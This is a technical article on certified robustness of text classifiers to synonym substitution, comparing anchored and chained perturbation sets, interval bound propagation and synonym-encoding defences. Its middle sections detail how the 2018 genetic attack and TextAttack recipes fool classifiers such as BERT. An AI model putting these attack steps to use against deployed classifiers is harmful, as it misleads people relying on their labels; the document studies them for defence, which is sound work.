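# How certified text-robustness methods build perturbation sets from word substitutions, and whether anchoring them to the original sentence stops meaning drift

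## What a certificate against word substitution promises

Certified robustness research in machine learning tries to prove, for a given input, that no change of a stated kind can alter a model's output. Much of the work on text concerns word substitution, where the proof guarantees that the model's answer stays the same under every allowed swap of words for near-synonyms. Researchers took the idea from image recognition, where the change is a little noise in the pixels. "A small change" has an obvious meaning there, because a pixel's brightness can move by one per cent. It has no such obvious meaning for words, so anyone who wants a certificate for text must first define which sentences count as close to the original.

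The model is usually a text classifier, which gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) worked with classifiers that sort news stories into four topics, separate fake news from real news, and mark reviews as positive or negative. IMDB film reviews are standard test data, and most examples below concern sentiment.

In a synonym-substitution attack, the attacker starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces some words with similar ones, trying different replacements until the label changes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) includes a review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters" changed the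 classifier's label from negative, with 78% confidence, to positive, with about 60%, although the review was still clearly negative.

Changing one word can flip a text classifier's label. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, found a classifier that labelled a film negative when it "fails loudly in execution" and positive when it "fails aloud". Stronger models are also vulnerable to word substitutions. Jin and colleagues' attack cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB reviews while changing 6.1% of the words. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, give an example in which a large language model's sentiment label can flip when "polite" replaces "thoughtful" in a sentence describing an airline's response to delayed flights.

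### Why testing runs out

Most defences for text use some form of adversarial training, in which developers attack their own classifier and train it on the inputs that fool it, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). But a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because a better search might succeed. In image recognition, better searches broke many defences that had looked sound.

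Huang and colleagues measured how misleading a failed attack can be, using short film-review sentences with up to three changes so that they could check every variant. An adversarially trained character-level classifier scored 74.9% against their typo attack, but only 25.8% when they tried every possible combination of typos. For synonyms the gap was much smaller, 76.8% against 74.6%, perhaps partly because the attack had fewer variants to miss. With three changes, no sentence had more than 5,136 synonym variants, while the number of typo variants reached more than 1.4 million.

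Longer texts have too many variants to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed every word of an IMDB review to change and counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review, with a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A computer that classified a billion variants a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof. Write f for the classifier, x for the original sentence and y for its correct label. The perturbation set B(x) is the set of whole sentences that the certificate covers, and the certificate establishes that

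f(x′) = y for every sentence x′ in B(x).

Most proofs for text use one of two techniques. The first is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used on image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. It encloses the numerical forms of all the allowed inputs in a box, then computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every value inside the network. If the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score, no input in the box can change the predicted label.

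Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that returns whichever label the old one gives most often when random noise is added to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method on images. If the most frequent label leads by a wide enough margin, no allowed change to the input can change the new classifier's output. Because the label frequencies are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with a high probability that the user chooses.

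Both techniques can fail to certify a sentence that has no harmful variant, because the limits are too loose or the margin is too thin. Certified accuracy, the share of test sentences that the classifier labels correctly and that receive a certificate, is therefore a lower bound on the share it labels correctly under every allowed substitution. With smoothing, this bound carries the same small chance of error as the certificates. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss a harmful variant.

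### Which sentences the set contains

Let x be a sentence with words x₁, …, xₙ. The synonym set S(w) contains the words that a method allows in place of w, including w itself, so a word can always stay unchanged. Some methods also check the surrounding text before they admit a word, so the set depends on the sentence x and the position i, and we write it S(x,i). People rarely write these sets by hand. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) takes the nearest neighbours of w, up to a fixed distance, in an embedding space, which represents each word as a point and places words of similar use near one another.

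The simplest perturbation set lets each position choose from its own list, whatever the other positions do. This is the product set,

P(x) = S(x,1) × S(x,2) × … × S(x,n).

Jia and colleagues certified classifiers on sets of this form in 2019, and Bouri and colleagues still use the same form in 2026. Other methods add a count budget, written R or δ, which limits how many positions may differ from the original. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) requires both that every new word come from the list for the word it replaces and that at most R words change. If R equals the length of the sentence, the budget has no effect and the set is again the product set.

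All of these are anchored sets. The original sentence fixes every allowed word, and each position changes at most once. (Randomized smoothing also needs a noise set for each word, from which it draws the random replacements. The noise set is part of the machinery of the proof, and the certificate does not have to cover the sentences it produces.)

Suppose the original sentence is "the film was good", with S(film) = {film, movie, picture}, S(good) = {good, decent, fine}, and no alternatives for "the" and "was". The product set then has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 sentences.

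| | good | decent | fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | the film was good | the film was decent | the film was fine |
| movie | the movie was good | the movie was decent | the movie was fine |
| picture | the picture was good | the picture was decent | the picture was fine |

With a count budget of one, the perturbation set contains only the five sentences in the top row and left-hand column: the original, two with a new noun and two with a new adjective. The other four, such as "the picture was fine", are excluded because they change two words.

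The budget hardly matters in a short sentence, but it greatly shrinks the perturbation set in a long one. If each of n words has m alternatives, the product set contains (m + 1)ⁿ sentences. A budget of R substitutions reduces this to the sum of C(n,k) · mᵏ for k from 0 to R, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n positions. With 45 words and four alternatives each, the product set has about 3 × 10³¹ sentences, roughly the figure for the median IMDB review. A budget of two reduces it to 16,021.

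### What chaining adds

Adding "adequate" to the list for "decent", and "mediocre" to the list for "adequate", doesn't change the anchored set. It still contains the same nine sentences, because its substitutes come only from the lists for the original words.

In chained substitution, the attacker instead looks up the word now in the sentence after each replacement. A chain is a sequence of words w₀, w₁, …, wₖ in which each word belongs to the synonym set of the one before it, but the last word need not belong to the synonym set of the first. So "good" can become "decent", then "adequate", then "mediocre", though each step looks defensible on its own. The table gains two columns and the total rises from 9 sentences to 15, assuming that the other words add nothing new. Three of the six new sentences call the film mediocre.

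Ye and colleagues assume that if one word is a synonym of another, the reverse is also true. Under this assumption, chains of synonyms divide the vocabulary into synonym components, which are groups of words that an attacker can reach from one another. In the example, "good" and "mediocre" are in the same component.

A count budget does not solve this by itself. "The film was mediocre" took three replacements to reach but differs from the original at only one position, so it is among the 7 sentences that chaining yields under a budget of one. Requiring the final word to appear on the original word's list excludes it. Jia and colleagues imposed this requirement in their 2019 work on interval bounds. They defined the allowed words relative to the original sentence and barred repeated substitution, which they said leads to "semantic drift".

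Measuring from the original helps only if the words on each list are close in meaning to the original word. If someone defined S(good) = {good, decent, fine, adequate, mediocre}, the set would be formally anchored but would contain the same 15 sentences as the chained one.

### Two ways for meaning to drift

Meaning drift is the gap in meaning between the original sentence and the altered one. It can grow through repeated changes at one position, as when "good" gradually becomes "mediocre", or through single changes at many positions. Suppose a review calls the acting good, the script good and the music good, and an attacker changes each "good" to "fine". Every replacement comes directly from the original word's list, but the review is now less positive.

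Attacks do produce changes on this scale. In one case that Jia and colleagues describe, the attack changed 15 words of a review to fool a normally trained classifier, and "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

Anchoring limits drift at each word position, while a count budget limits drift across the whole sentence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose meaning could be measured as a distance and each listed substitution moved it by at most ε. A chain of k substitutions could then move one position by kε. Anchoring cuts this to ε, but a sentence with n replaceable words could still move by nε in total. A count budget that allows at most R words to change reduces that total to Rε. Real changes in meaning do not add up so neatly, because two may cancel out or one may alter the sense of neighbouring words.

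Jia and colleagues compare their set to image noise in which every pixel may shift slightly. The comparison fits the mathematics well, but a faint change to every pixel can be invisible, whereas a reader can see every change to a text, as Alzantot and colleagues point out. A product set may replace every word that has a synonym at once, and nobody can know the total effect on readers without asking them.

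### What the proof leaves to assumption

The proof shows that f returns y on each sentence in the set, without using what the sentences mean. Whoever built the set assumed that they mean the same as the original sentence. The original papers are fairly open about this assumption. Jia and colleagues choose their lists so that an altered sentence is "likely to be grammatical and have the same label". Ye and colleagues write that "it is expected" that all the sentences mean the same to human readers.

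These two assumptions differ in strength, because a sentence can keep its correct label while losing much of its meaning. Replacing "good" with "mediocre" in an article about a film leaves its topic label correct but makes its sentiment label wrong. A substitution list can therefore be safe for one task and unsafe for another, even though the proof is the same for both.

A list can be too narrow. The running example omits "great" and "flick", so the certificate gives no protection against an attacker who uses them.

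A substitution list that is too wide penalizes some correct predictions. Suppose a sentiment classifier earns a certificate for "the film was good" over the 15 chained sentences, which include "the film was mediocre." The certificate is valid, but it proves that the classifier labels the mediocre film positive. A classifier that correctly labels that sentence negative cannot earn the certificate, so it scores lower on certified accuracy.

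Sets defined only by a count of edits also make the assumption. Wang and colleagues define their certificate as covering any sentence within a given number of changed words. Taken literally, that includes changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad", which takes only one substitution. *AdaptDel* (2025), a paper on certificates for edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions), lists this problem among its limitations, calling edit distance "still a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

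## Chained substitution: the 2018 genetic attack and what synonym chains connect

Alzantot and colleagues designed the attack that turned "terrible acting" into "horrific acting" for an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier but can submit any text and read the predicted label and its confidence. The attack is a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate texts, recombines the more successful ones and makes random changes to the results. Each change starts from the latest version of the text, so substitutions can form chains.

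### How the attack changes a text

A routine named Perturb makes every substitution. It takes the current text and replaces one word, as follows:

1. It picks a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. Words with more near neighbours have a higher chance.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space and drops any that lie farther away than 0.5.
3. A language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, ranks the remaining candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words. The routine keeps the top four.
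4. It tries each of these in the text and keeps the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

Ordinary word vectors would be a poor basis for step 2 because they reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" can end up close together. Alzantot and colleagues therefore applied counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, to a standard set of vectors called GloVe. The language model adds a fairly weak check on fluency. It keeps the four highest-ranked candidates even when none of them fits well, and it removes nothing if the word has four neighbours or fewer.

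The search begins by running Perturb 60 times on the original to produce 60 slightly different texts. If the classifier mislabels the most promising one, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise that text passes unchanged into the next generation and 59 new texts join it. To make each new text, the algorithm draws two parents at random, favoring those that come closer to fooling the classifier. It takes each word from one parent or the other at random, then runs Perturb once on the result. The attack fails if it has not succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes more than 20% of a review's words.

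Alzantot and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 film reviews that a neural network had labelled correctly. It fooled the network on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb greedily and repeatedly, without a population, succeeded on only 52% and changed 19% of the words.

Perturb looks up the neighbours of the current word and does not record the original word. Two calls at the same position can therefore move a word a distance of up to 1.0 from the original, twice the stated limit.

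Repeated changes to the same position need not be rare. A text in the last generation that the algorithm checks can result from 20 calls to Perturb. If each call picked at random from 60 replaceable words, an average of two or three positions would change more than once. The figure may be higher for long searches, because Perturb is more likely to pick words with many neighbours.

### Why Jia and colleagues changed the reference text

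Jia and colleagues took their substitutions from this attack but determined the allowed words from the original sentence. They did this partly because of semantic drift, but also gave two other reasons that would hold even if meaning never drifted.

They objected that the attack has a "hard-to-define attack surface", because changing one word can allow or forbid changes to others. Suppose the language model accepts both "decent" and "fine" after "the film was", but only "fine" after "the picture was". An attacker who starts from "the film was good" can reach "the picture was decent" by changing the adjective first and then the noun. If the attacker changes the noun first, the model rejects "decent". Because the order of the edits matters, checking whether a sentence belongs to the set means searching for a sequence of edits that produces it.

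Recombination makes the set even harder to describe, because a new text can take "picture" from one parent and "decent" from the other although the language model never scored the two together. Interval bounds, by contrast, need a fixed list of allowed words for each position.

The remaining reason was the amount of computation. Every change creates a new context, so the language model has to score the candidates again. An unsuccessful attack on one review calls Perturb 1,240 times, with eight candidates per call, so it needs nearly 10,000 scores. Lists fixed by the original sentence need at most eight scores per word. Alzantot and colleagues limited reviews to 100 words in the 2018 experiments, so each review would need at most 800 scores, computed once.

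Jia and colleagues also describe a different fluency filter, which allows a replacement only if it does not lower the text's log-likelihood, a language model's measure of how probable the text is, by more than a set amount. They attribute this rule to the 2018 attack, but that attack's paper describes a ranking instead. The difference matters for an anchored set because a threshold, unlike a ranking, can reject every candidate at a position.

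So anchoring was partly for convenience. It made the perturbation set easy to state and quick to compute, whether or not the listed words preserve meaning.

### Which text the attack software compares with

Many researchers run published attacks through TextAttack, an open-source Python library, instead of the original code. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes the library's versions of 16 attacks, each combining a search method with a list of constraints on the altered text. According to the library's *Constraints API Reference*, every constraint must have a setting that determines whether it compares each new text with the original (true) or with the most recent version (false).

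The TextAttack recipe for the 2018 genetic attack sets this to false for both word distance and the language model, which agrees with the paper. But the recipe also forbids changing the same word twice, a rule that does not appear in the paper's description of Perturb. The word being replaced is therefore always an original word, so its distance is the same whichever text is the reference, and substitutions cannot chain at one position. The language model check still depends on earlier changes elsewhere in the sentence.

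TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API* warns that this recipe uses a very slow language model and suggests a faster recipe modelled on the work of Jia and colleagues. The faster recipe also prevents the same word from being changed more than once, and its language model compares each new word with the original word. Two other recipes, BAE and BERT-Attack, take their candidate words from BERT. They also prevent repeated changes to a word, and they check the changed sentence's similarity to the original.

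"The genetic attack" can therefore mean at least three searches, and a classifier's accuracy under attack depends on which one the tester ran. When Morris and colleagues tested the faster version on film reviews, it succeeded 73.0% of the time and changed 4.0% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% in the 2018 paper. They had expected a lower success rate because the faster version has stricter language constraints. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring, because they also attacked a different network, used another language model and sampled only 100 reviews.

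Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, define a successful attack using constraints that compare the original text with the final one. A step-by-step check doesn't guarantee that these constraints are met, because a chain of substitutions can stay within a word-distance limit at every step and still exceed it between the first word and the last. In their survey, texts from the genetic attack scored an average of 2.70 out of 5 for preserved meaning.

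The choice of reference text still matters in practice because researchers still build attacks of this kind. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) proposes another genetic algorithm that uses GloVe vectors to suggest replacement words.

### How far the chains reach

Jia and colleagues measured how much of the vocabulary the chains connect while considering a shortcut to robustness. If a classifier treated each word and all its neighbours as the same word, no substitution could change its output, and nobody would need to compute bounds. But neighbour lists overlap, so the classifier would have to merge whole synonym components, meaning all words linked by a chain of neighbours (the transitive closure of the neighbour relation).

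They worked this out for a vocabulary of 50,000 words:

| Group | Words | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| One class that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" | 19,122 | 38% |
| All smaller classes together | 6,489 | 13% |
| Words with no neighbours | 24,389 | 49% |

Of the words outside the giant class, 79% have no neighbours. About three quarters of the words that do have neighbours belong to the giant class. Jia and colleagues concluded that merging each class would lose "a significant amount of information". A sentiment classifier built this way would receive the same input for "the film was excellent" and "the film was terrible".

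Counter-fitting was supposed to keep such words apart. It can keep "terrible" off the list for "excellent", but the closure still puts both words in the same class if any chain of links connects them, and each link may be short. A giant class can form even when the lists are not especially bad. In a purely random network, one large connected group appears once the average number of links per node exceeds one. Synonym networks are not random, but with lists of up to eight neighbours, their average can be well above one.

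The count overstates what an attacker could do in practice, because it uses the neighbour lists before the language model has filtered them. In any particular sentence, the filter would remove some links. But this may not help much, since the filter scores fluency, and "the film was bad" is as fluent as "the film was good".

A rare word may have a common word among its eight nearest neighbours without being among that word's eight. Merging treats this link as running both ways, but an attacker can follow it only from the rare word to the common one. The route between two words may also be too long for an attack that stops after 20 generations.

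For a certificate, however, the problem is serious even if no attacker ever finds the route. If usable links do connect "excellent" to "terrible" in a film review, a classifier can earn a certificate over the chained sentences only by mislabelling one of the two, and better training or tighter bounds would not change this. (Chained groups can still supply the random noise in randomized smoothing.)

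### Merging words without merging everything

Two defences do give linked words a shared code, but both try to avoid grouping every word that a chain of synonyms connects. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) places an encoder before the classifier to replace each word with its cluster's code. It uses counter-fitted vectors and the same distance limit of 0.5 as the 2018 attack, with up to ten neighbours per word.

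Their algorithm goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least. It gives each word without a code the code of its closest neighbour that has one, or makes the word its own code if no neighbour does. It then gives the same code to any neighbours still without one. Because it never merges two existing codes, it can avoid the giant class.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the words. Suppose the links "good"–"decent"–"adequate"–"mediocre" run both ways and the algorithm starts with "good", which passes its code to "decent". If "adequate" comes next, it takes that code from "decent" and passes it to "mediocre", so all four words share one code. If "mediocre" comes before "adequate", it has no coded neighbour, so it gets its own code and passes that to "adequate". "Decent" and "adequate" then have different codes although they are neighbours.

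Merging a chain erases the difference between praise and faint praise, but breaking it leaves an attacker a substitution that changes the classifier's input. Wang and colleagues therefore test their defence with attacks and offer no certificate. On film reviews, the accuracy of a convolutional network with the encoder fell from 86.8% to 66.4% under the most damaging of three attacks. The attack would have had no effect if every permitted substitution had kept the same code. For BERT, the corresponding drop was only from 89.5% to 89.3%.

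Across three datasets and four types of classifier, the encoder lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. To test whether merging words might destroy useful distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news stories with arbitrary words, and a normally trained network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence that merging is safe for sentiment classification, because a story about football remains recognizable without several of its words, whereas a film review may depend on one adjective. They also found that raising the distance limit above 0.5 weakened the defence, which they attributed to "semantic drifts".

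*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) directly compared full merging with tighter clusters, though for typos instead of synonyms. It allowed one typo inside every word of a sentence, which gives "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million variants. Two words are linked if they can become the same misspelling. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut".

Their simpler encoding gives one code to each connected component, the counterpart of a synonym component. Every misspelling of a vocabulary word then gets the same code as the word, but unrelated words merge too. "At" and "about" share no typo, yet chains of other words put them in the same component. The alternative encoding starts with every word separate and merges clusters only while the gain in stability outweighs the loss of information. This keeps "at" and "about" apart, but typos of a rare word such as "abet"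 may get different codes.

Either way, a sentence's millions of variants usually reduce to a handful of encodings. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every encoding and compute its exact accuracy under the worst allowed typos. Interval bounds give only a lower limit on it. The table lists their averages over six language tasks alongside the film-review results for synonym encoding.

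| Defence | Accuracy without merging | Accuracy with merging | Accuracy with merging, on altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym encoding, convolutional network (Wang and colleagues) | 88.7% | 86.8% | 66.4% (worst of three attacks) |
| Synonym encoding, BERT (Wang and colleagues) | 92.3% | 89.5% | 89.3% (worst of three attacks) |
| Typos, connected components, BERT (Jones and colleagues) | 86.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% (exact) |
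| Typos, tighter clusters, BERT (Jones and colleagues) | 86.2% | 76.1% | 71.3% (exact) |

The typo defence lowers accuracy far more, but it covers a much larger set of changes and comes with a guarantee, so the rows for the two defences are not directly comparable. The typo results can be compared fairly with each other: merging whole components lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and the tighter clusters lowered it by 10.1. The tighter clusters also did slightly better under the worst typos, even though they allow some typos to change the code, because they gave the classifier more information.

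Jones and colleagues write that their framework "extends easily" to synonyms. The connected-component version would merge all 19,122 words in the giant class. The tighter version looks more promising, but its measure of lost information treats all words as equally unrelated symbols. By that measure, merging "good" with "bad" loses no more information than merging "good" with a synonym as common as "bad". They note that word embeddings could replace these symbols. A synonym version would probably need something similar, with vectors that separate praise from criticism better than the ones that produced the giant class.

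## Interval bounds over every combination of synonyms

Merging synonyms protects a classifier by hiding the differences between words, whereas interval bound propagation keeps the words distinct and calculates how far the allowed substitutions could push the classifier's output. Jia and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify predictions against every combination of substitutions, with no limit on how many words change. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants, yet computing a certificate took about five milliseconds for their convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans a text a few words at a time.

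### From a word list to a box

A network first turns each word w into a vector φ(w), a row of numbers called coordinates. For position i and coordinate j, the method takes the smallest and largest values among the allowed words:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x,i).

These intervals form the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vector of every word on the list. The computation grows with the total length of the lists, not with the number of sentences the lists can produce. A 45-word review with five words on each list needs only 225 vectors.

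One coordinate per word is enough for the running example, "the film was good". Suppose this coordinate is the word's score, and the classifier labels the sentence positive if the scores add up to more than 0.4.

| Original word | Allowed words and scores | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| the | the 0 | [0, 0] |
| film | film 0, movie 0.1, picture −0.1 | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| was | was 0 | [0, 0] |
| good | good 1.0, decent 0.6, fine 0.7 | [0.6, 1.0] |
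| Whole sentence | sum of the scores | [0.5, 1.1] |

The lower bound of 0.5 is above the threshold, so the sentence is certified, meaning all nine variants keep the positive label. The bound is exact in this case because "the picture was decent" scores 0.5.

Adding "adequate", which has a score of 0.3, to the list for "good" widens the adjective's interval to [0.3, 1.0]. The lower bound for the sentence drops to 0.2, and certification fails. Tighter bounds would not help, because "the film was adequate" scores 0.3 and the classifier labels it negative. Since a certificate must cover the whole set, the nine original variants also lose their guarantee.

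### Why the lists must be fixed in advance

Interval bounds can be calculated only if the list of substitutes for every position is fixed in advance and the positions are treated as independent. Anchoring the lists to the original sentence meets both requirements. The choice of noun, for example, cannot change the list of adjectives, so the perturbation set is the Cartesian product of the lists.

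If each list depended only on the word being replaced, the sentences reachable by chaining substitutions would still form a product, but with longer lists at each position. In the running example, the 15 chained sentences are three nouns times five adjectives. But the box for "good" would have to extend to "mediocre", and in a real vocabulary perhaps to "terrible". The more basic obstacle is the genetic attack's language model, which lets a change at one position alter the list at another.

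Jia and colleagues avoid this in the way they apply their own filter. Its language model scores a window of up to six words on either side of position i and admits a candidate w from the neighbour list if

log P(window with w at position i) ≥ log P(original window) − 5.

The other words in the window stay as they were in the original sentence, so the filter can shorten each word's list once, separately from the others, and any combination of the remaining replacements is still allowed. With natural logarithms, a margin of 5 lets a replacement make the window up to about 148 times less probable, so the filter is quite permissive.

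The drawback is that the language model never scores two changes together. Suppose the original sentence is "the film was good", and the model accepts "the picture was good" and "the film was decent" but would reject "the picture was decent". That last sentence still belongs to the perturbation set, because each of its new words passed alone. In one review, the attack changed "bad cliched writing" to "wicked corny writing". The filter had scored "wicked" beside "cliched" and "corny" beside "bad", but not "wicked" beside "corny".

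Anchored lists also allow some poor substitutes. The appendix to the 2019 paper includes a review in which "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" became "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie". In the same review, "incredible" became "unthinkable", and "till" became "unless" in a remark about waiting for the DVD to come out. Each new word comes from the original word's own list, so these changes did not result from chaining substitutions.

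### Carrying the box through the network

Each kind of layer needs its own rule for turning input intervals into output intervals. Gowal and colleagues had already given rules for affine layers (weighted sums plus a constant) and for monotone functions, which never decrease as their input grows. These are enough for a CNN. An LSTM, which processes a text word by word, also multiplies values to control what information it keeps from earlier words. Attention uses softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to one. Jia and colleagues added rules for multiplication and softmax.

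| Operation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, a·v + b | m − r | m + r | 2v₁ − v₂ with v₁ in [0.5, 1.1] and v₂ in [0, 1] gives [0, 2.2] |
| Monotone function σ | σ(ℓ) | σ(u) | ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2] |
| Product of two values | smallest of ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂, u₁u₂ | largest of the four | [−1, 2] × [3, 4] gives [−4, 8] |
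| Softmax weight of item c | exp(ℓ_c) / (exp(ℓ_c) + Σ exp(uⱼ)) | exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)) | two scores in [0, 1] give weights in [0.27, 0.73] |

In the affine rule, m = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b is the midpoint and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2 is the radius, where |a| takes the absolute value of each weight. The maximum therefore uses the upper end of the interval for each positive weight and the lower end for each negative weight. The sums in the softmax rule run over all items except c. An item's softmax weight is greatest when its own score is as high as possible and all the other scores are as low as possible.

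### Points that no word occupies

With two coordinates, much of a box can be empty. Suppose the three adjectives have the values below and the classifier adds the two coordinates together.

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| decent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| fine | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Box | [0.6, 1.0] | [0.0, 0.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |

All three words contribute 1.0, but the box allows anything from 0.6 to 1.4. Its worst corner, (0.6, 0.0), combines the first coordinate of "decent" with the second coordinate of "good", and no word lies there. If the nouns keep their earlier scores on the first coordinate, with 0 on the second, and the threshold is raised to 0.8, all nine sentences score at least 0.9 and the classifier labels them positive. The interval calculation gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so it cannot certify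 the prediction.

Changing coordinates before drawing the box solves this. If the new coordinates are the sum and difference of the old ones, all three adjectives have a first coordinate of 1.0. The sentence's lower bound becomes 0.9, which is exact.

Jia and colleagues let the network learn such a change by passing fixed, pretrained word vectors through a trainable linear layer and ReLU. They then drew the box around the results. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, they could not train a CNN to certify more than 52.2% of the development reviews, which were held back for tuning.

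Later layers can loosen the bounds further, because the intervals do not show which values move together. If one value in [0.5, 1.1] feeds two branches and a later layer subtracts one branch from the other, the true answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.6, 0.6]. Jia and colleagues suggest that the many steps in an LSTM may amplify this looseness.

### Training the network to suit the bounds

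A network trained in the usual way gets almost no certificates, so the bounds have to be part of training. For each training text, let L be the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and let U be the interval method's upper limit on that loss over the whole product set. Training minimizes the total of

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U,

where κ sets the weight on the worst case. Jia and colleagues used κ = 0.8 for IMDB. Because every interval rule is itself an ordinary calculation, the usual gradient methods can reduce U along with L.

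Starting with full-sized boxes makes the problem harder, so each box began as just the original word's vector and grew to full size during training. Halfway through, the interval [0.6, 1.0] for "good" would be [0.8, 1.0]. Using full-sized boxes from the start reduced certified accuracy on the development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a simpler bag-of-words network, which ignores word order.

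They trained the classifier on the full neighbour lists, without the language-model filter, so that it would not adapt to one particular filter. They applied the filter only in testing.

The neighbour lists cover a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and no word outside it can change. A classifier could score well on certification by relying on those fixed words, without being robust in practice. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted them from the IMDB reviews. But they kept the 24,389 vocabulary words that have no neighbours, and a classifier could rely on those in the same way, though perhaps with less benefit if most of them are rare.

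### The results in 2019

The experiments used IMDB and SNLI. In SNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker could change only the second sentence. The attack was a version of the genetic algorithm restricted to the same anchored lists, so the true accuracy under that perturbation set lies between the two accuracy columns below.

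| Task and network | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | Random substitutions added to training data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IMDB, CNN | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| IMDB, bag of words | Interval bounds | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Interval bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Standard | 2.3% | 40.5% |
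| SNLI, bag of words | Random substitutions added to training data | 7.7% | 68.5% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Interval bounds | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | Interval bounds | 72.4% | 73.7% |

For the best IMDB network, only eight of the 1,000 test reviews withstood the attack but could not be certified by the bounds. Looseness is therefore a small problem for a network trained against its own bounds. For the network trained with random substitutions, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 35 points, so these results don't establish how robust it is.

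Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered text. The CNN fell from 89% to 81% on reviews, and the bag-of-words network fell from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The robust CNN reached only 86% on its own training reviews, and enlarging it did not help. Jia and colleagues thought that better optimization or tighter bounds might help.

They also counted how many words the attack had to change to succeed. Against the robustly trained CNN, it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. Errors that needed many simultaneous changes, whose small effects on the classifier added up to a wrong label, almost vanished, as one would hope from training against all combinations at once.

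In an experiment with artificial data, an LSTM classified sequences by whether their first and last words were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. Interval bounds certified the LSTM as robust on all 1,000 test sequences. This shows that interval bounds can work even when the substitute words have nothing in common, as long as the correct answer doesn't depend on them.

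### Smaller boxes

The 74.2% figure depends partly on the filter that shortened the lists. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) reran the 2019 method without a language model or a limit on the number of substitutions, and certified 68.6% of IMDB reviews. The filter may not explain the whole difference, since this was a separate run. They got no usable figure with BERT, and explain that the intervals can grow exponentially with the network's depth until they are too wide to certify anything.

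A later improvement changed the word vectors but not the perturbation set. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained the vectors so that each word's synonyms lie close to it on every coordinate, which shrinks the boxes that enter the network. For each word, their loss takes the largest gap to any synonym on each coordinate and adds these gaps together.

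Anchoring the perturbation set keeps "adequate" out of the certificate for "good", but synonym chains can still link the two words during training. Pulling the vector for "good" towards "decent", and "decent" towards "adequate", also brings "good" closer to "adequate". Wang and colleagues note that synonym pairs can connect words that are not synonyms, so shrinking the boxes alone would draw those words together too. Their loss therefore also pushes each word away from a random sample of other words, up to a set distance. When they made that distance very small, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell sharply.

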